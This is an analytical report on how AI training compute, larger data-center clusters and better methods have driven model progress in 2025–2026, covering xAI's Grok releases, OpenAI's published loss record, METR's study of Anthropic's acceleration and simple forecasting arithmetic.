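SpaceXAI released its next major model, Grok 4.5, on July 8, 2026. The company trained it on "tens of thousands" of GB300 chips, a newer Blackwell version, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026). That is less than a quarter of the roughly 440,000 chips at Colossus 2 by then. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!*, the base model was new, and its training included trillions of tokens of data from Cursor, a coding tool. Aixploria's *Grok V9-Medium* describes what appears to be the same base model, with 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as the model then serving Grok's users.

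SpaceXAI followed with two updates within eleven weeks. It changed mainly the training in one and also enlarged the model in the other, which makes them useful to compare. DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench both test long software tasks.

| Update | Main changes | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 to 4.6 (August) | longer supplemental training, new data, better optimizer, broader RL | 54.0% to 65.9% | 15.7% to 26.0% (version 3.0) |
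| Grok 4.6 to 4.7 (September) | larger base model, longer RL on harder tasks | 65.2% to 71.0% | 20.3% to 38.0% (version 4.0) |

The August gains came without a larger model. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) explains that the company used Grok 4.5 to rewrite example solutions for its successor and filtered out the bad ones. It doesn't report how much extra compute the company used, so better data and more training are both possible explanations.

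Grok 4.7 has 2.1 trillion parameters, 40% more than Grok 4.6, according to IT之家's *马斯克预告Grok 4.7* (2026). If SpaceXAI also used 40% more text, pretraining compute roughly doubled. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports the DeepSWE score at "high" effort, the same setting as for Grok 4.6, so DeepSWE is a fairer comparison than Terminal-Bench. Grok 4.7 is larger and had longer RL, but it gained about half as many points on DeepSWE as the August update did. Its gain on Terminal-Bench was bigger, partly because it ran at a higher effort setting, which lets the model think longer.

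Musk's forecasts for these models were too optimistic. In August he predicted that Grok 4.7 would surpass every other model. By mid-September he rated it about equal to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 and below Opus 5.1, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026).

Grok 4.8 is larger still, with 2.5 trillion parameters. On November 10, Musk wrote that it was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) also reports that he thinks Grok 5 could overtake the Anthropic model within months. According to *Grok 4.8* (Schock, 2026), the model still had no official release date or published benchmark scores on December 6. Musk's judgment is therefore the main public evidence on its quality, though he had a commercial reason to rate it higher than he did.

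### The delay from cluster to model

The table pairs each large expansion with the next major model that could have used it. The opening dates are Epoch AI's estimates.

| New capacity | Opened | Next major model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first 100,000 chips | September 2024 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 5½ months |
| Colossus 1, doubled to 200,000 | February 2025 | Grok 4, July 2025 | about 5 months |
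| Colossus 2, first 110,000 chips | October 2025 | Grok 4.5, July 2026 | about 9 months |

Grok 4.5 almost certainly trained at Colossus 2, although SpaceXAI's announcement doesn't name the site. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had expected Colossus 2 to be fully training large models in early 2026. Musk announced on May 25 that the new base model had finished training, and fine-tuning and RL took about six more weeks.

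In all three cases, the site had time to grow again before the model was released. Colossus 2 quadrupled in size between October 2025 and June 2026, so judging Grok 4.5 by the size of the site on its release day would overstate the cluster available when work began by a factor of four. Models that use the largest phases of 2026 may not be released until 2027.

More chips don't shorten every part of the delay. In mid-September, Musk expected Grok 4.8 to finish its initial training within the week, but he didn't announce the start of RL until November 10. He blamed part of the wait on rewriting the company's RL and inference software in C and C++, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). The team also revised the examples it uses for fine-tuning. A larger cluster would have done little to speed up either job.

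Grok 5 has taken the longest. SpaceXAI had planned to release it by the end of 2025, according to R&D World, which also repeats a rumor that it has 6 trillion parameters. In May 2026, SpaceX's securities filing described it as "currently being trained" at Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Grok 5 may be the best test of the site's value, but its results can't be used as evidence yet.

### Why the fastest builder didn't hold the lead

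In November 2026, SpaceXAI had the world's largest AI data center, while Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the top ECI scores, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The simplest explanation is that SpaceXAI has the largest site but doesn't use all of it for its own models. By June 2026, it had agreed to rent about half of its Memphis chips to Anthropic. Rivals also have more capacity at other sites. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing 4× a year. A ranking of single sites leaves out most of that. SpaceXAI also got less from the chips it kept, given the 11% utilization that The Information reported.

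Staff turnover probably hurt too. In March 2026 Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt. Fortune (2026) reports that nine of his 11 co-founders had left by then. He also admitted that Grok trailed Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, and aimed to close the gap by mid-year, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*. xAI hired two senior people from Cursor to help. The largest gains in coding came after those hires and the arrival of Cursor's data, so both may have helped. But Colossus 2's chips arrived in the same months, so it's unclear which contributed more.

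SpaceXAI can reasonably argue that these comparisons understate what it achieved. The company was founded in 2023, years after its main rivals, and released Grok 4 within about two years. In August 2026, Grok 4.6 tied Claude Opus 5 for first place on an index of agent tasks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (24/7 Wall St., *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark*, 2026). SpaceX also argues in its filing that owning its computing infrastructure speeds up training and iteration (*xAI burned $6.4B last year*). The pace of releases in the summer of 2026 supports this, but the delays to Grok 4.8 and Grok 5 don't.

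The company aims for low cost as well as high scores. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Musk calling Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, Grok 4.5 used about 16,000 tokens per task and solved 64.7% of them, while Claude Opus 4.8 used about 67,000 and solved 69.2%. Output from Grok 4.7 costs $6 per million tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5.1. Grok 4.7 beat Fable 5.1 on electrical engineering (64.0% to 56.4%) and legal work (19.6% to 6.7%), but scored far lower on Terminal-Bench (38.0% to 57.9%).

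The result can also depend on the software around the model. Grok 4.5 trailed Claude Fable by 4 points on DeepSWE 1.0, where each model used its developer's own tools, and by 17 points on version 1.1, where all the models used the same simple tools. The two versions differ in other ways, so the tools may not explain the whole change. Either way, a developer's claim to be close to the lead is stronger when several tests support it.

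### OpenAI: GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025 but has not published the training compute for either. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's training compute had historically grown about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation. As a rough guide, this suggests a tenfold increase for half a generation, or about 2 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also puts the cost of training GPT-4.5 slightly below Grok 4's cost of around $500 million.

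OpenAI's launch table compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (math) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| MMMLU (exam in several languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

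GPT-4.5 improved substantially on GPT-4o, scoring 18 points higher on GPQA and 27 points higher on AIME. Many users still found the gains modest for such a large and expensive model, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service within months. The gains looked small mainly because reasoning models had raised math and coding scores much further at far lower cost. GPT-4.5 did best on the exam that tests broad knowledge, where more pretraining should help most. OpenAI published pretraining losses in November 2026 that measure this kind of gain more directly.

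GPT-5, released in August 2025, reversed the usual pattern. Epoch AI concludes that it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI achieved this by focusing on post-training, the stages after pretraining, which include RL. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million on pretraining and the same amount as before on post-training.

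Epoch AI considers the tenfold figure rough, because it depends on the benchmark and on limited data. If it is approximately right, the change in method was equivalent to more than three doublings of pretraining compute.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and gained from both the methods and the model's size. Epoch AI argues that it lacked the time. RL on a larger model requires slower, more expensive experiments and many good training tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, made a similar point when he wrote that pretraining "isn't dead, it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up". Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes him in explaining why developers held back from very large pretraining runs.

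OpenAI spent more on research compute in 2025 even though the final training run of its main model shrank. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on research and development compute, which covers experiments as well as final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Even at close to $500 million, GPT-4.5 would have taken only about a tenth of the 2024 budget. Anyone who judged the value of the new hardware by the size of the 2025 run would have missed most of what the hardware was used for.

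Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because post-training would soon take up a large share of total training compute. It therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra was available by September 2026, but the prediction can't be tested without a public figure for its training compute.

### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic's Mythos line may reflect a large jump in model size. In a draft announcement that leaked in March 2026, the company described the new class as "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models". It released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organizations in April. The model scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. Anthropic did not disclose the model's parameter count or training compute.

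Outsiders have to infer the size of Mythos Preview from clues such as price. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for it, five times the price of Opus 4.6. If price is proportional to the number of parameters a model uses for each token, Mythos would use five times as many. It would then need five times the pretraining compute with the same amount of training text, or 25 times as much if the text grew in proportion to the model. The price is therefore compatible with anything from 2.3 to 4.6 doublings of pretraining compute, or fewer if Anthropic charged more because its chips were scarce.

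The training compute of an earlier model is little help in estimating how much Mythos used. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, based mainly on comparison with other models of its generation. If Opus 4.6 used about the same, Mythos would have taken between 7.5 × 10^26 and 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP. The 300,000 H100-equivalents that opened at New Carlisle in June 2025 could do the smaller run in about 75 days at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision. The larger run would take about a year, longer than the time between that opening and the release, so the upper end is unlikely unless Anthropic used lower precision or more chips. Anthropic also trains on Google's TPUs, so nobody outside the company can say which new phase, if any, made the model possible.

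Later Opus models suggest that size wasn't the only cause of the improvement. By July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, closing about two thirds of the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If Opus 4.8 is no larger than its predecessors, better training produced most of the gain within a few months. But Anthropic hasn't disclosed the size of Opus 4.8, and may have used a larger model to help train it. Mythos fits the view that a big increase in compute can bring a big improvement, but without a compute figure, we can't tell how much each doubling added.

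### A strong model from much less compute

Chinese developers have less access to advanced chips and often publish more about how they use them. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5 in February 2026 and disclosed that the model uses 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. The standard formula puts its pretraining compute at 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (28.5 × 10^12), or about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is roughly a seventieth of the estimate for Grok 4 and a third of the estimate for GPT-4.

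SpaceXAI's July 2026 comparison includes a later model in the series, GLM 5.2.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 80.4% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 59% |
| Grok 4.5 | 64.7% | 53% |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.1% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 67% |

On SWE-bench Pro, GLM 5.2 beat GPT-5.5 and came within 3 points of Grok 4.5. On DeepSWE, it was 9 points behind Grok 4.5 and 23 behind GPT-5.5. If GLM 5.2 used about as much compute as GLM-5, a developer using a tiny fraction of Grok 4's training compute can come close to much better-equipped rivals on some tests. The weaker DeepSWE score suggests this doesn't hold for every kind of software work.

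The result is compatible with the regression across released models, which gave about 1.3 ECI points per doubling of compute. At that rate, a seventyfold difference, or 6.1 doublings, is worth 8 points, about half a year of recent progress. A well-run developer with little compute would trail by months and could still lead on particular tests. The pretraining figure also omits RL and any compute that went into answers taken from other developers' models.

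### Limits of the comparisons

Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and probably Mythos all used several times the compute of earlier models and were clearly better. But changes in method produced gains of similar size, as with GPT-5 and Grok 4.6, and let rivals catch up without training runs as large as the biggest ones. Extra compute seems to have helped most when a developer had a new method on which it had not yet used much compute, as xAI did with reinforcement learning in 2025.

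Before-and-after comparisons overstate the effect of a larger cluster because developers tend to expand when they already have promising methods. Good early results justify a larger run and help developers raise money for it, so some of the improvement that follows would have happened on the old cluster. Companies also publicize unsuccessful runs less, which biases the record in the same direction. One known example is Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model that, according to Epoch AI, didn't clearly outperform competitors' best models.

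The comparisons can also understate the value of hardware, because experiments on larger clusters may have produced some of the better methods, such as those behind GPT-5. Only the developer knows which experiments led to which improvement. These histories can't establish how much of the progress in methods came from having more chips, because they cover so few companies and their compute figures are mostly outside estimates.

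## Developers' internal records: training loss and the speed of research

Developers can measure how well their base models predict text and how much their research has sped up, while outsiders have to guess. Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published part of their records, and Anthropic showed METR more in private. Since February 2026, OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast as it did in the three years before. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they were until October 2025. Faster growth in training compute doesn't seem to explain the change at Anthropic. It may explain part of the change at OpenAI, but OpenAI's loss chart doesn't show how much compute each model used.

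### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is another name for loss, and a base model has finished pretraining but hasn't yet gone through RL. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that most other methods harness that intelligence. He acknowledges that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

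OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. Private code is a more reliable test than a public benchmark, whose questions may have leaked into the training data. OpenAI had already relied on this kind of test for GPT-4.5, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the values. The right-hand column converts each one into the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

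| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Progress between these points was uneven. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss than the models just before and after it, about the same as the much later GPT-5.5. Steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 had a far lower loss, and an unreleased internal model has a lower one still.

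OpenAI admits that the sample of held-out code is small. It also points out that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's log-perplexity, so the record omits any gain from longer thinking.

### METR's two-line fit

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, leaving out the unreleased model. The fitted loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. In the nine months to November, it falls by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

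The exact ratio is uncertain, because the trend line is short and only a few models determine its slope. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from 4 to 10 times, depending on how it fits the trend.

Under standard scaling laws, steady growth in compute should make the loss fall more and more slowly. If compute grows 5× a year, as it recently has for leading language models, the formula from Kaplan and colleagues (exponent −0.05) implies that the loss shrinks by 7.7% a year. That is a drop of 0.070 when the loss is 0.90, but only 0.054 when it is 0.70.

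A formula with a floor implies a sharper slowdown. Suppose no model could reach a loss below 0.40 on OpenAI's code, and the gap above that floor shrank with compute as in the corrected Chinchilla fit. Starting from 0.90, the loss would fall by 0.125 in the first year, 0.093 in the second and 0.070 in the third.

At a loss of about 0.90, these two formulas predict a drop of 0.07 to 0.125 a year. OpenAI's loss fell much more slowly than that in the years before February 2026 and faster in the months afterward, so both periods need an explanation.

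### How much compute hardware alone would require

The same formulas show how fast compute would have had to grow if hardware were the only cause. The calculation assumes that OpenAI's methods and data stayed the same, that the loss was 0.90 in February 2026, and that exponents fitted to web text also hold for OpenAI's code. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Kaplan and colleagues did find that loss on other kinds of text roughly followed loss on the training text, but they studied far smaller models.

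| Formula | Yearly growth for a drop of 0.022 | Yearly growth for a drop of 0.156 | Total growth from GPT-4 (0.91) to the 0.76 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor, exponent 0.05 | 1.6× | 45× | 37× |
| Floor of 0.2, exponent 0.178 | 1.2× | 4× | 4× |
| Floor of 0.4, exponent 0.178 | 1.3× | 8× | 7× |
| Floor of 0.6, exponent 0.178 | 1.5× | 62× | 41× |

Growth of 45× or 62× a year is far beyond anything in the construction records, but growth of 4× or 8× is not. Whether hardware alone can explain the recent drop in loss therefore depends on the floor, which outsiders don't know. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, the floor makes up 97% of the loss at the scale of current training runs, which suggests that the higher floors in the table are more realistic. If so, hardware alone can't explain the drop.

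OpenAI's record looks less remarkable over the whole period. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and OpenAI had the 0.76 model by November 2026 at the latest. Even the largest total in the table, 41×, is about 2.7× a year over that time. Leading developers' training compute grew 5× a year, or almost 400× over 3.7 years. So the loss fell less between 2023 and 2026 than expected from normal hardware growth, and most of the fall came at the end.

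### A delayed catch-up

That pattern fits the explanation a pseudonymous commenter gives in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the online forum LessWrong. The commenter says it is widely known that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a base model called Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break in METR's chart.

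gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later. The largest training runs last three to four months by outside estimates, so OpenAI had time for at least one more large run. It could also use computing capacity that had built up while pretraining was stalled. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, but considers it the leading one and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

OpenAI's shift to RL for GPT-5 supports part of this account, though it suggests that pretraining stalled partly by choice, not only because runs failed.

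A catch-up would also be temporary. Once OpenAI runs out of unused methods and chips, its loss should fall by no more than about 0.1 a year. If the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year through 2027, the catch-up explanation will look much weaker.

### Larger clusters, better methods and AI assistance

The timing is reasonably consistent with an effect from larger clusters. OpenAI's Abilene campus quadrupled its capacity between September 2025 and May 2026, a rate of 8× a year. At Colossus, models came out five to nine months after the expansions they could have used, and a similar delay would place the effect of Abilene's first phases in 2026. But OpenAI already had other clusters, so its total capacity grew by a smaller factor. Part of Abilene also probably served users or ran RL.

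If Brockman's description of Spud is accurate, better methods must have contributed. Their effect may have depended on the larger clusters, because the benefit of many methods grows with training compute, as Davidson notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). A developer that collects such methods for two years while its training runs stay the same size sees little benefit from them. When it then doubles the size of its runs several times, it gains from the compute and the methods together, and even with complete records it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

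Evidence that AI assistance caused the break at OpenAI is thinner. Spud drew on research from 2024 and 2025, when AI tools were weaker, so most of the work behind it probably had less help from AI than the work behind later models. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI writes that a rapid series of basic advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. On that forecast, the largest effect of AI assistance is still to come.

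### Could the break be an artifact?

Toby Ord, the philosopher who compared the returns to RL and longer thinking, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but considers it possible.

A change of tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, could distort the comparison because loss is an average per token. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.90 on a passage of code with 300 tokens, for a total of 270. If a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 285 tokens, a model that predicts it equally well still has a total loss of 270, but its average rises to 0.95. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it's unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If they don't, the switch could have hidden some progress and made the early line too flat. A tokenizer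 change couldn't have caused the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI switched again.

The small sample is also a problem, though every model was tested on the same code, so an unusually easy or hard passage affects all of them. A change in the training data would be harder to detect. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code in the training text as something developers adjust. A developer that raises this share should get a lower loss on code even if its models improve less on other text.

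Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. That would separate the effect of larger runs from the effect of better methods and data, because efficiency gains would appear as a lower loss at the same compute.

### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic published its own curve on December 4, in an article by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, a lead author of the 2020 scaling-law study. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of the difference to the years before, when Anthropic's loss kept falling and OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different datasets, so comparing their losses can't establish which has the better base model.

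This comparison strengthens the catch-up explanation for OpenAI, because the developer without a long stall has the weaker break. But if loss really began falling faster at both companies, a problem specific to OpenAI can't be the whole cause. Larger clusters, better methods and AI assistance could all have affected both.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main reservation is that loss does not account for RL. At Anthropic, large-scale RL greatly improved capability, including ECI scores, but hardly changed the loss.

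### What loss leaves out

OpenAI's models also became more capable without much change in loss. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 both came out during a long period when the loss of OpenAI's base models, apart from GPT-4.5, barely changed, yet GPT-4o scored 9% on AIME and o3 scored up to 88%. Two models with similar loss can therefore perform very differently if one has had much more RL and can think longer before it answers.

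Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress happens without any change in loss. He studied open-weight reasoning models, whose base models outsiders can test directly. Among models whose base models had equal perplexity, the ECI rose 52% as fast as the record for open models did in the same period (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was about the same whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture of pretraining data.

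About half of recent progress in these models therefore came from something other than better text prediction, mainly post-training and longer thinking. Ivanov isn't sure the figure applies to the leading closed models. Some open models also learn from the answers of stronger closed ones, which could raise their scores without lowering their loss.

Trends in loss and capability also differ in 2026. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the METR Capability Index (MCI), shows a break at that point. On December 5, three METR researchers suggested that models differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens. A model that uses long answers well can score higher on a benchmark even if its base model has hardly improved. Models can write as much as they need when they are scored for the ECI and the MCI, so both indexes reflect the strength of the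 base model and how well the model uses long answers, while loss reflects only the strength of the base model.

The researchers think the balance between the two abilities has changed over time at OpenAI. Gains from longer answers could have kept benchmark scores rising while the loss was flat, and better base models could have provided some of those gains instead in 2026. Overall ability would then rise fairly steadily even though its sources changed. METR presents this as a possible explanation in a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

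If the note is right, a larger pretraining run can lower the loss sharply without a matching jump in the benchmark trend, so the sevenfold change in loss doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast.

### Loss as a basis for limits

Pachocki proposes using loss to slow AI development when safety work falls behind. Every developer would accept the same "common limits", defined partly by loss, and would keep its models below a limit until it could understand and monitor them well enough.

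A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a limit on compute because it covers improvements from both more compute and more efficient methods. Under a compute limit, a developer can still train better models by finding more efficient methods. This matters because efficiency seems to have driven much of the recent acceleration, according to a METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase. Ajeya Cotra of METR also supports tracking perplexity and building limits around it.

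But a new cluster would keep much of its value even if loss reached a limit. The owner couldn't use a doubled cluster to pretrain a model past the limit, but could still use it to run more RL, let models think longer and serve more users. Ivanov concludes from his study that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if his result holds for closed models. Record ECI scores for reasoning models rise by about 14 points a year, and 52% of that is about 7 points. Progress would then be about as fast as it was for models without reasoning, which gained 6 points a year.

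Developers would also need a common test. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove much of the tokenizer problem. Choosing the text is harder, because rivals may train on any private code that a company shares for testing. Don't Worry About the Vase argues that companies should publish anyway, since the trend within one company's models is informative even if nobody can compare loss levels between companies.

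### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic measures the speed of improvement more directly, because it starts from capability instead of loss. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

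The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR compared growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3× or 3×. It suggests that the result across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

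METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls that figure substantially uncertain. If Anthropic used to gain 1 point in some period and now gains 1.9, AI assistance would account for 0.72 of the additional 0.9 points and other changes for 0.18. Without AI assistance, Anthropic would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

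Hardware still contributes in this account. Training compute kept growing, and its usual growth is part of the 1 point that Anthropic would have gained anyway. The models that help with research also run on accelerators, so a larger cluster could speed up progress even if no training run grew faster than before. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, names compute for experiments as another input that might have sped up separately.

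Davidson sees the result as evidence against the most extreme view of compute as a bottleneck, that extra research labor hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute would limit the speed-up to several times today's pace.

### What METR couldn't publish

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Those estimates would have helped outsiders judge how much of Anthropic's progress came from better methods and how much from more compute. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain about how to combine it.

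*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The benchmarks are close to saturation, which makes differences between the newest models harder to measure.

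METR also reports that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions may come soon. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models to be low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

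### Did Anthropic's acceleration come from reasoning models?

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun that year, offers another reading in a comment on METR's findings. The pseudonymous writer looked at each developer's record scores separately. The speed-up in the ECI in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose pace roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace didn't change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company therefore had one speed-up of similar size, and nobody credits coding agents for OpenAI's, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's might likewise be the effect of large-scale RL on reasoning, arriving a year later.

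This reading could explain why METR found a speed-up of only 1.4× across all developers, since OpenAI's faster pace was already part of the earlier period and raised the baseline. METR partly agrees about the timing, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

Anthropic's loss curve counts somewhat against the RL explanation. Kaplan reports that RL hardly changes pretraining loss, so a late shift to RL can't explain why the loss fell faster in 2026. However, the change in the curve is small, and something else could have improved pretraining while RL raised the benchmark scores. Future scores will be a better test. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve, whereas a one-time shift to RL should leave a faster but steady pace. So far nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line, though the data are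 sparse and noisy.

Model size may also account for part of the change. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart of AECI scores and finds that a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data well. Judging by its price, Mythos Preview may have used 2.3 to 4.6 more doublings of pretraining compute than the Opus models before it. At 1.3 ECI points per doubling, the average across released models, that would add 3 to 6 points. The recent trend on METR's chart is 29 points a year, so a jump of that size equals only five to eleven weeks of progress. A larger training run could explain a one-time jump of that size, but METR argues in its assessment that a jump alone can't account for the scores that followed.

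## Forecasting models: from a doubled cluster to a pace of progress

A one-time jump in capability brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, while a faster pace brings distant milestones forward much more than near ones. In the simplest model, one extra doubling of training compute is a one-time jump that brings later milestones forward by about three months. Models that also treat compute as an input to research give larger estimates, but their predictions differ on what happens when compute grows more slowly.

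### One doubling is worth about three months

Suppose capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, so that every doubling adds the same number of points. Training compute grows about 5× a year. Better methods add perhaps 3×, close to the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. Effective compute then grows 15× a year:

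log2(5 × 3) ≈ 3.9 doublings a year, and 12 months ÷ 3.9 ≈ 3.1 months per doubling

A developer that doubles its training run ahead of schedule gets the model it would otherwise have had three months later. Its lead over its old path then stays at three months.

| Growth in training compute per year | Gain from methods per year | Effective doublings per year | Value of one extra doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
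| 5× | 3× | 3.9 | 3.1 months |
| 4× | 3× | 3.6 | 3.3 months |
| 6× | 3× | 4.2 | 2.9 months |
| 5× | 1.57× | 3.0 | 4.0 months |
| 5× | 10× | 5.6 | 2.1 months |
| none | 3× | 1.6 | 7.6 months |

The second and third rows use the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth, and the answer barely changes. The assumed rate of improvement in methods matters more, because an extra doubling saves less time when everything else improves faster. The 1.57× comes from the small-scale experiment with yearly recipes and datasets, and the 10× is a rumor Davidson mentions about leading companies.

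The pace changes only if doublings come more or less often. If training compute doubled twice as often, growing 25× a year, progress would be 1.6 times as fast. If compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same rate, progress would continue at 41% of its present pace.

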